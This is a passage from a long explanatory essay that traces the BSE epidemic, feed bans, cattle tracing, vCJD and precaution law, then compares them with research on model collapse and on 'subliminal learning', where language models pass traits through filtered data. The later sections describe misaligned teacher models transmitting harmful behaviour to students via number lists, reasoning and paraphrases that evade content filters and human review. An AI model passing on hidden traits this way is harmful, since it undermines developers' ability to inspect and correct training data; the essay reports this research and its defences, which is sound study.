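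The ban on selling beef on the bone was a smaller precaution, and the case for it was weaker. The government introduced it in December 1997, after experimenters found infectivity in the dorsal root ganglia. SEAC had estimated a roughly 5% chance that such beef would cause even one death in the following year. Ministers lifted the ban two years later.

The European Union (EU) consolidated its own rules in May 2001 in Regulation 999/2001, usually called the TSE Regulation. It bans nearly all animal protein from farm feed and requires abattoirs to remove "specified risk material", the successor to SBO. It also requires governments to look for the disease. As Nielsen and colleagues recount, member states had previously relied on farmers and vets to report sick animals. The regulation required them to test all cattle over 30 months old that were slaughtered for food, and those over 24 months that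 died on the farm or were sent for emergency slaughter. In the mid-2000s EU laboratories were testing about ten million cattle a year.

### Passports and the duty to trace

When a vet found a cow with BSE in 1987, nobody could reliably find the calves that had shared her feed. Britain introduced cattle passports in July 1996 and a central database in September 1998. Each animal has numbered tags in both ears and a passport that records its birth, its mother and the farms it has lived on. Farmers report every birth, movement and death, and an animal without a passport cannot enter the food supply.

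These records allow officials to find an infected animal's "cohort", which the TSE Regulation defines as cattle born in the same herd within a year of the case, plus any that lived alongside it while both were under a year old. After a cow in Scotland tested positive in 2024, officials traced 45 such animals. They culled and tested 43, all negative, according to the UK government's *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* (2026). The other two had already gone for human consumption without a test, according to the UK government's report on the investigation. One of the cow's two recent calves had also gone for human consumption untested.

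The EU extended tracing to all food and feed in its General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002. Article 18, which took effect in January 2005, requires every food and feed business to know who supplied it and which businesses it supplied, and to give this information to the authorities on request. Officials call this "one step back, one step forward". No central register holds the whole chain, so an investigator tracing a burger goes from the shop to the factory, then to the cutting plant and the abattoir, and from there uses the passport system to trace the cattle.

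The duty costs firms little because each records only its own suppliers and customers, but Article 18 does not expressly require a firm to link incoming goods to outgoing ones. A factory that buys meat from 50 suppliers and sells to 200 customers could comply by producing both lists, and an investigator with one bad delivery would have to treat all 200 customers as possible recipients. Separate EU rules on beef are stricter and require a label with a number linking the meat to an animal or a group of animals. For mince, the group can be large. Even with perfect records, an investigator in the early 1990s could have traced a burger containing recovered meat only to a group of about 1,000 cattle.

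### The fall in cases

Defra counts 37,056 confirmed BSE cases in the United Kingdom in 1992. WOAH's annual series, which differs slightly from Defra's, shows the decline after 1992.

| Year | BSE cases in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 37,280 |
| 1996 | 8,149 |
| 2000 | 1,443 |
| 2004 | 343 |
| 2008 | 37 |
| 2012 | 3 |

Because BSE has a five-year incubation period, the 1996 rules could have had little effect on these figures before about 2001. The decline until then came mostly from the leaky 1988 ban and the repairs made to it in 1994 and 1995. From 2001 the count also includes infected cattle detected only by laboratory testing, so the true decline across that year was steeper than the recorded one.

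Nielsen and colleagues estimate that the share of EU cattle with classical BSE fell by 38.3% a year between 2008 and 2024, halving about every 17 months. They expect EU testing to find 0.02 classical cases in total from 2025 to 2029. The forecast excludes Great Britain, where cases have declined more slowly. Britain had one classical case in 2015. If cases had then fallen at the EU's rate, about 0.14 would be expected in total from 2021 onwards, but there have been three, in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The UK government describes occasional cases as in line with its projections, and three is a small number, but these cases suggest that some small source of infection has outlasted the epidemic.

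The latest case was a seven-year-old beef cow in Dumfries and Galloway that died in August 2026. No one had noticed any signs of BSE. FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026) reports that APHA culled 47 related animals, all of which tested negative, and found no breach of the feed rules. The agency considered contamination from calving, past burials of livestock, and old feed in a silo that the farm had removed in 2021, and rated each as highly unlikely. Old feed is at least consistent with the dose experiments, in which a milligram of infected brain infected one calf in fifteen. Farmers are still advised to replace or thoroughly clean any silo used before August 1996.

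European scientists had the same difficulty in 2017, when they reviewed 60 BSE cases in cattle born after the EU's total feed ban of 2001. They judged feed the most likely source but could not prove it for any one animal, because years had passed and farms had kept few useful records.

Great Britain and Northern Ireland now hold WOAH's safest rating, "negligible risk", according to APHA (2025), but a single case can still close an export market. *BSE case prompts the Philippines to ban UK beef* (Food Safety News, 2026) reported the ban in October, about six weeks after the Scottish case.

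The total cost depends on what one counts. The £4.2 billion that British agriculture departments expected to spend by 2001 excludes lost trade. Britain resumed limited exports in 1999, but the EU did not fully lift its ban until 2006.

### Precaution becomes law

Britain challenged the export ban in the European Court of Justice. It argued that the European Commission had acted to calm the beef market rather than to protect health, and that a worldwide ban was disproportionate. The Court dismissed the case on 5 May 1998. SEAC had called exposure to BSE the most likely explanation for the first ten human cases, and nobody knew how large the risk was. The judges held that the EU could act in such a situation before "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". They also gave weight to the ban being temporary while scientists gathered information.

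The judges did not use the term "precautionary principle" in that passage. The EU treaty mentioned the principle only in connection with the environment, but later courts cited the judgment as authority for applying it to health. In February 2000 the Commission published a communication on how it would use the principle. Under this policy, precautions should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures and reviewed as new data arrive. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing, and they may decide who has to produce the missing evidence. MAFF could have used a provision like that last one in 1988, when it assumed that infection required a large dose and did not ask anyone to check.

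Article 7 of the General Food Law turned much of this into a legal test. If authorities assess the available information and identify a possible harm to health, but scientific uncertainty remains, they may adopt provisional measures while they wait for a fuller assessment. They must restrict trade no more than necessary and review the measures "within a reasonable period of time". In a 2002 case about an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's lower court ruled that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. MAFF would probably have met the test in early 1988. It knew that the disease resembled scrapie and that sick cows were being sold as beef, and it had laboratory evidence that such agents can change when they move between species.

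The law sets no length for a reasonable period, and governments can disagree about when it has ended. The EU allowed some British beef exports again in August 1999, but France kept its own ban because its food safety agency was not satisfied. The Court ruled in December 2001 that France had broken EU law, and France lifted the ban the following year. A single member state could not simply keep applying a precaution that the EU had reviewed and changed.

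### Withdrawing the precautions

In July 2005 the Commission published the TSE Roadmap, a plan for relaxing the BSE rules. The first change, which affected steak, raised from 12 to 24 months the age at which abattoirs had to remove the backbone. Scoop's *EC proposes to allow return of beef on the bone* reported that member states agreed to this on the advice of the European Food Safety Authority. From 2009 governments could raise the ages for testing, and from 2013 they could stop testing healthy cattle at slaughter.

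The feed ban lasted longer. In 2021 the EU allowed processed protein from poultry in pig feed and from pigs in poultry feed, insect protein in both, and collagen and gelatine from ruminants in feed for other animals. It relied on research showing that pigs and poultry do not naturally catch TSEs, and on new DNA tests that can tell pig protein from cattle or poultry protein. MAFF's lack of such a test had been one reason the original ban was so broad. Protein from ruminants remains banned in ruminant feed, and no animal may be fed protein from its own species.

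Defra consulted on the same changes for England and Wales in 2025. Most of the 736 responses came from members of the public, and most opposed the changes. According to Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026), 614 respondents opposed allowing pig protein in poultry feed and 72 supported it. Many objected on ethical grounds or thought the diet unnatural, and some feared disease. The British Veterinary Association accepted Defra's view that the old rules were effective but dated from a time when little was known about BSE.

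Defra proposed that plants keep the permitted proteins physically separate from feed for other species. Trade associations replied that most mills making pig and poultry feed use the same production lines, stores and lorries for several species, so complete separation would be "costly and impractical". Mills worked in much the same way in 1988. A leak today would be much less dangerous, because ruminant meal is still illegal in pig and poultry feed, abattoirs destroy the brain and spinal cord, and hardly any cattle are infected. For BSE to spread again, all of those protections would have to fail together. But the new rules permit a longer loop, in which pigs eat poultry protein and poultry eat pig protein. Nobody has identified a disease agent that survives that loop, and the case for the change depends partly on none existing.

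Defra and the Welsh government decided to go ahead with the change, then postponed it so that it could form part of a wider agreement with the EU on food and animal health. The two sides published the agreement after a summit on 20 November 2026. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) describes it as committing Britain to continuing alignment with EU rules. The agreement will not take effect until March 2028 (Harvey, 2026, *UK-EU SPS agreement*). British shops can already sell pork from EU pigs raised on the feed that British farmers may not use.

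The Council of the European Union's *BSE monitoring in Europe* (2026) sets out a request from Belgium, supported by eleven other countries, to cut BSE testing quickly. EU countries tested 956,398 cattle in 2024 and found three cases, all atypical. WOAH changed its standard in 2023 and now recommends testing only animals with signs that could be BSE. Belgium estimates that following that standard would cut its costs by 90%.

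Nielsen and colleagues gave experts the clinical records of the 55 BSE cases that the EU and the UK had confirmed over the previous ten years and asked whether each animal would have qualified for a test under WOAH's approach. The experts agreed that three would have qualified and 28 would not, but they could not agree on the other 24. No farmer or vet had reported any of the EU cases as suspected BSE. Systematic testing had found them, mostly in animals that died on the farm.

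The panel recommended continuing to test cattle that die on the farm, with or without those sent to emergency slaughter, from the age of 60 or 72 months. Starting at 72 months would halve the number of tests and still find 89% to 97% of the cases the present system would find, depending on the type of BSE. This seems better than full alignment with WOAH, which is the source of Belgium's 90% saving but would return Europe to relying on people to notice sick cattle.

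### Deaths from vCJD and the early forecasts

By February 2025, 178 people in the United Kingdom had died of vCJD, and no known patient was still alive (National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit, 2025). Examination of the brain had confirmed the diagnosis in 123 of those who died. About 50 more people in other countries had caught the disease by 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease*. British deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and had fallen to five a year by 2005. The most recent was in 2016.

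Early forecasts were far wider than this. Simon Cousens and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 1997, calculated that the final toll could be from 75 to 80,000. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues put it between 63 and 136,000. The ranges were so wide mainly because nobody knew the incubation period. Ten early deaths point to 100 infections if one infected person in ten falls ill within seven years, but to 100,000 if only one in 10,000 does. Researchers could not tell which was the case until deaths had either kept rising or begun to fall.

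The forecasts narrowed quickly once deaths levelled off. In 2001 Alain-Jacques Valleron and colleagues used the ages of the victims to predict 205 deaths in total, and at most 403. Two years later Ghani's group expected about 40 further deaths, with a range from 9 to 540, and 57 people have died since the end of 2002. Aldy and Viscusi called the early estimates "wildly inaccurate", which is fair to the upper figures that made headlines, but the published ranges did include the eventual toll. Those ranges were wide because the data could show so little, which made them of little use to a minister deciding what to spend.

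### Infection without illness

vCJD also spread between people through blood transfusions. The surveillance unit and the blood services compared their records, found 18 vCJD patients who had given blood before they fell ill, and traced 67 people who had received it. Three of the 67 developed vCJD, between six and nine years after the transfusion. A fourth died of something else, and in 2004 pathologists found abnormal prion protein in the patient's spleen. The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit's *Twenty Seventh Annual Report 2018* (2024) also describes a haemophilia patient, identified in 2010, who had no symptoms but had an infected spleen, probably because of blood products. Four in 67 understates the risk, because many of the recipients died of their original illness too soon for vCJD to appear.

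The government acted before the first of these cases came to light. It stopped using British plasma for blood products in 1998. By the end of 1999 the blood services were also removing white cells, which probably carry much of the infectivity, from all donations. Doctors have not traced any infection to a transfusion given since then. In 2021 regulators allowed manufacturers to use British plasma again for antibody treatments.

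The number of people infected is less clear. Noel Gill and colleagues examined 32,441 appendices that British surgeons had removed between 2000 and 2012 from patients born between 1941 and 1985. Prions collect in the lymphoid tissue of the gut, so an appendix can reveal an infection that has not reached the brain. They reported in the *BMJ* in 2013 that 16 samples contained abnormal prion protein, or about 1 in 2,000, with a margin of error from roughly 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 1,250. In a population of 60 million, that rate would mean about 30,000 carriers, compared with 178 deaths.

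Most of those carriers may never fall ill, and some of the positive results may have nothing to do with BSE. To check this, Gill's group tested appendices from people they expected had not been exposed. They found two positives among 14,692 samples from operations in the 1960s and 1970s, and five among 14,824 from people born in 1996 or later. The study could not determine whether a few people carry abnormal prion protein for some other reason, or whether people were exposed to BSE through food for longer than scientists had thought, both before 1980 and after the controls of 1996.

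If one blood donor in 2,000 carries the protein, and the blood services collect about two million donations a year (an assumed round figure), carriers give about 1,000 donations a year. There has been no known transmission since 1999, so it seems that carriers' blood is rarely infectious, that removing white cells works, or that the illnesses are still to come.

Everyone has two copies of the prion protein gene, and at position 129 each copy codes for either methionine or valine. About 40% of British people have methionine on both copies, and every confirmed vCJD patient genetically tested before 2016 was in this group. A 36-year-old man who died of vCJD in 2016 had one of each, like about half the population. Of the 16 appendices that tested positive for abnormal prion protein, four came from people with one of each and four from people with two valines, so BSE can apparently infect all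 three groups.

Kuru shows how long people in the mixed group, with one methionine and one valine, might take to fall ill. John Collinge and colleagues found 11 cases in Papua New Guinea between 1996 and 2004, all in people born before the funeral feasts ended in the late 1950s. Their incubation periods were at least 34 to 41 years, and some of the men had probably been infected for more than 50. Most of those tested were in the mixed group. BSE crossed to people from another species, which usually lengthens incubation. Someone who ate infected beef in 1990 and had a 50-year incubation would fall ill in 2040.

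Doctors might not recognise such a case. The 2016 patient's symptoms and brain scans fitted ordinary CJD, and only the post-mortem showed that he had vCJD. A person who falls ill at 70 would look even more like an ordinary case, and the surveillance unit can examine the brain only if the family agrees.

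## 2023 to 2026: does training AI on AI output degrade it?

In July 2023 a research group based mainly at Rice University named a fault in AI after mad cow disease. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on pictures that earlier generators had made, and the pictures got worse. They called this Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD ("autophagy" comes from the Greek for "self-eating"). Most researchers call it model collapse. Richard Baraniuk, who leads the group, said in Rice University's *Breaking MAD* that he found the name MAD "more apt".

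The group tested three kinds of training loop. In the fully synthetic loop, they trained each new generator only on pictures from earlier generators. They began with 70,000 photographs of faces, and over the generations the pictures became less realistic and less varied, while a cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. In the synthetic augmentation loop, they also trained each generator on the same fixed set of real pictures. Quality and variety still fell, but more slowly.

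In the fresh data loop, each generator trained on synthetic pictures and a new batch of real ones, and the decline stopped. Quality settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and synthetic data, regardless of how good the first generator was. A modest amount of synthetic data could even help, because it carried information from real pictures that the newest generator had not been trained on.

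Developers also tend to keep a model's best-looking output and discard the rest. When the researchers simulated this, the pictures stayed realistic for longer but lost variety faster, and the faces looked more and more like one person.

A year later, *Nature* published a similar experiment with text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles, fine-tuned the next model on the output, and repeated the cycle. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about churches, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. The damage was smaller than this example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who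 examined the 2023 version of the paper in *Position*, reported that prediction error rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov's group kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

Rare material disappears first. If one example in 10,000 covers an unusual subject, a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it.

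### A worked example

If you draw 100 values from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 values from the fit, and keep repeating this, the spread tends to shrink. The usual fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample average. This is slightly too low on average, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The expected variance falls by 1% each round, leaving about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. Over the same 100 rounds, the centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

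The 37% is an average, pulled up by a few runs in which the variance happens to stay high. The median run ends at about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still falls to about 36%. Alemohammad's and Shumailov's groups both used this corrected fit and proved that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that what happens in almost every run is more informative than the average, and this example supports that argument.

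Larger samples make the process much slower. With 10,000 values per round, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that any fixed sample size eventually leads to collapse, but a sample that grows fast enough prevents it. If the sample started at 100 and doubled every round, the expected loss of variance would never exceed about 2%.

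### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each round discards the old values. AI developers have no reason to discard old data, since the older web is still there when they train the next model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacing the data each round with accumulating them, so that each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models have produced.

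They calculated the difference for linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose each generation adds T examples, each example has d inputs, and the noise in the examples has variance σ². After g generations the expected error is:

- replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × g
- accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The factor σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved the formula for replacing data. In the formula for accumulating data, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's if the data are replaced and about 1.63 times if they accumulate. Accumulating limits the error because the batch from generation g makes up 1/g of the data when it arrives, and its noise adds to the squared error in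 proportion to the square of that share.

Experiments with small language models gave a similar result. Gerstgrasser's group trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose with each generation when the researchers replaced the earlier stories with model-written ones, and stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old. Adding stories also gave later models more training text, so the group tested replacement with synthetic sets of the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly. With a face-image generator, error rose even when data accumulated, but much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses. The text experiment is limited because OpenAI's models, not people, had written the original stories.

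Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier result by asking whether more data keep helping when a fixed share of them is synthetic. In their simplest case, with N examples in total and a synthetic share p, the error is approximately

σ²d/N + p²c²

where c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real data. The first term shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the second does not. Beyond some size, extra data barely help unless the developer removes nearly all the synthetic part. Giving poor synthetic examples less weight did not solve this, because the best weight turned out to be close to zero.

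The group stressed that even 1% synthetic data can have this effect, but at 1% the floor is only c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are equal, the ordinary error does not fall to the level of the floor until the dataset has 10,000 examples per input. At 10% synthetic data, this happens at 100 examples per input. When the researchers trained small language models on a mixture that included good synthetic stories, progress slowed, but their prediction that it would eventually stop was an extrapolation.

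These two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of error. In Gerstgrasser's formula, each generation adds fresh random noise, which averages out as data accumulate. In Dohmatob's, the synthetic data are wrong in a consistent way, so adding more only repeats the mistake. Real models probably make both kinds of error.

### What "collapse" means

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some authors meant any increase in error, others an increase without limit, and others a loss of variety or of rare data. The same result can therefore count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In Alemohammad's augmentation loop, the gap between real and generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped growing. Alemohammad's group counted this as MAD, while Gerstgrasser's group thought it supported their view that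 accumulating data avoids collapse.

The review argues that the alarming predictions depend mostly on synthetic data replacing all the real data, and that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely when the two accumulate together. It also calculates that in the simplest model, where a system repeatedly copies a sample of its own output, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. With roughly a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, developers could train trillions of models before seeing collapse begin.

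However, rare material can vanish long before total collapse, which is the most extreme outcome. The reviewers expect some of this loss, with much of the harm falling on minority groups, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so the review is not neutral. The review's point about definitions still holds up, and *Context Collapse* reports that at least eight definitions remain in use.

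Developers train models on the output of one another's models as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models with no stable source to those that learn from them. The risk therefore depends on the origin of the synthetic data as well as its share of the training set.

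### How much of the web is machine-written

The web is still a main source of training text, and several groups have run detection software on samples of pages to measure how much of it AI has written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used pages from the Internet Archive. The other studies used Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, counts only articles. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) count old pages as well as new ones.

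| Measurement | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, first half of 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | about 50% (mostly AI-written) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | more than a third |
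| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | about 33% |

The 10% and 33% figures for English pages are hard to reconcile. Both groups used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, but Visokay's group added a second detector for English, corrected for missed and wrongly flagged text, and left out very short pages. Much of the gap probably comes from these choices, so any single figure needs caution.

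It is clearer that the AI share of the web is rising than how large it is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Both can be true, because new pages add to the stock of old ones and raise the overall share even if the AI share of new pages stays constant.

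AI text is less common on central websites, meaning those that other important sites link to. It appears on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. Developers who favour central sites would collect less of it, but would also lose small sites where people write about unusual subjects.

Dolezal's group also found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, which fits the worry about lost variety. They found no significant sign that factual accuracy fell as the share of AI text rose.

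### Synthetic data on purpose

Language models kept improving as the AI share of the web grew, and developers also deliberately added synthetic text to their training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested one round of training on synthetic text at large scale. Mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of existing text improved the results. Textbook-style synthetic text often made them worse, even when most of the mixture was natural. The difference may arise because a rephrased page keeps much of what its human author knew.

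The study is evidence against the idea that any use of synthetic data harms a model. It covers only one round of training, so it does not show what happens after ten. But a developer can choose the data for each round and test the new model before starting the next.

### How far the comparison with BSE goes

The name Model Autophagy Disorder describes the loop well, but the damage behaves differently from a prion. Diluting infected tissue in more cattle feed could cause more cases of BSE, whereas random errors in synthetic data matter less as the developer adds good data. In Dohmatob's theory, even consistent errors shrink in proportion to the square of the synthetic share.

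The larger difference is latency. A farmer waited about five years to see whether a calf's feed had been safe. Renderers in 1985 had no test for the BSE agent, and they did not bear most of the harm from spreading it. An AI developer can keep some human-written text out of training and measure how well a new model predicts it as soon as training ends. If the model is worse than its predecessor, the developer has an inferior product to sell and a strong reason to fix it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of older web text, so they can return to data from before AI-generated text became widespread.

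On this evidence, a general loss of quality from synthetic data does not need the kind of regulation that BSE did. That conclusion is weaker for rare material, because a model's average score can stay level while it gets worse at an uncommon dialect or a rare disease. The people who lose most may be too few for the developer to notice. But a regulator or researcher who suspects such a loss can write a test for it now, whereas MAFF could not test a healthy-looking calf for BSE. It is harder to find faults that no one thinks to test for, including traits that one model can pass to another through data that look harmless.

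## 2025 to 2026: hidden traits and planted data that pass through filters

One language model can pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to love owls, using a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages. They had this model, the teacher, continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out every answer that was not a plain list in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

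Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the journal version of the work. The figure was 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, so training on numbers alone does not produce the preference.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems, and it extended to harmful traits. The team used a misaligned teacher, meaning here one that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on such a teacher's number lists became misaligned, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on its mathematical reasoning also became misaligned, even though the team kept only correct and harmless-looking examples.

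Cloud's group also looked for the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, showed examples to a model in its prompt instead of training on them, and read many themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed a trait.

A content filter removes words about owls, but the preference seems to pass through in the pattern of numbers the teacher model generates. Rendering had a similar weakness, since it dealt with salmonella but not reliably with prions. The comparison is weaker for testing the result, because a developer can train a student model on the filtered data and question it soon afterwards, although this reveals only the traits that someone thought to ask about.

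### The shared starting point

Cloud's group proved a theorem about the simplest case, and a short calculation shows the idea. The teacher and the student start with identical weights. The teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. For any input, let J describe how the model's output responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's output, with squared error as the measure of imitation, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

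Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This holds even though J depends on the input, so the input can be number lists, code or anything else.

The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it covers only one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also requires both models to start from the same weights, because a weight change that makes one model prefer owls need not produce that preference in a model whose weights are arranged differently.

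The first experiments fitted this. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not affect a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved version. These results were alarming for developers who train models on the output of their own earlier ones, but they also suggested that using a teacher from another model family could be a safeguard.

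### Can traits cross between model families?

More than a year later, the safeguard looked weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the numbers experiment with many pairs of models from Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. Some versions of these models differ only in their starting weights or in the order or choice of their training data. The researchers compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. The table counts students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only, so it overstates the typical student's gain.

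| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

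Transfer between different models occurred but was mostly weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after the student had been trained so long that its general language ability had declined.

The barrier was lower with a different training method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In related tests, students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage by the end of training. This channel is less hidden than number lists, because the teacher's probabilities cover every word, including animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names sharply reduced transfer but did not always eliminate it. Tang and colleagues consider on-policy distillation especially relevant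 because developers increasingly use it.

They also cite two groups that transferred preferences between model families through ordinary text, after filtering out mentions of the subject. Such text can still carry faint associations. For example, a model told to love New York might recommend public transport more often than other models, and any student model could learn from that.

The need for a shared base model therefore resembles the species barrier, which makes prions less likely to pass from cattle to people but does not stop them. The species barrier protected most people who ate infected beef, but many AI models have no such protection. Developers often train a model on the output of a closely related one, and thousands of people can fine-tune copies of the same open-weight model. In these cases the teacher and student are the same "species", and transfer is strongest.

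### Is it an artefact of one training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect depends on how researchers fine-tune the student. LoRA is a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, which takes less compute than training the whole model. A higher "rank" lets the added weights represent more complex changes. In their tests on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for eagles.

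Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student trained under Qwen's standard prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% under an empty prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

Four months later, Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia while training all the weights, without LoRA. Their model had only 160 million parameters, so Nief's result may still be true of larger models. The claim in Nief's title is probably wrong as a general rule, but the evidence that the effect is fragile still holds. The effect would matter even if it occurred only with LoRA, because so many people use LoRA.

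The groups also disagree about which models are susceptible. Nief's group found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that related traits moved together in the same model family, as they did in other models. Nief's group counted answers that named the animal, while Zhao and Zhong measured changes in the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change what the model usually says.

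A model can pass a preference to other models through paraphrases of unrelated text, even when the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a teacher model faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, student models whose teacher preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the owl result could have been chance.

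The researchers then had the teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The gain was 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, about the same as before. Students of a neutral teacher, trained on the same insults, showed no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. A human checking this dataset for bias would probably have seen a bias against dolphins.

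### Looking for the examples responsible

A filter that cannot detect a trait from the content of the training data might still detect the examples that cause it. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour by comparing the weight changes the example would produce with those that would make the behaviour more likely. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three models with three animals each.

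The best method worked well in some cases, such as a Qwen student with a preference for dogs. The 30% of number lists that the method ranked highest produced the full effect, and removing the highest-ranked lists brought the preference below the untrained model's level. The method was much less effective for elephants in the same model, and on OLMo, ranking whole lists was nearly useless except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

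A rival approach, which worked better on individual numbers, finds the places where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers and hides those places from the student. But it requires other teachers for comparison, which a developer who does not know what is wrong would not have. Data attribution also requires knowing which behaviour to look for, as do several other proposed defences, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). By contrast, MAFF's scientists knew they were looking for ruminant protein in cattle feed, though they still struggled for years to test for it.

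Testing a student model only for its teacher's known trait may miss the trait that strengthened most. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in each of 30 set-ups. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait strengthened more in the student than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher told to favour emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. They tested only students and teachers with the same base model, so they did not establish what happens between model families.

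### Ten generations of recycling

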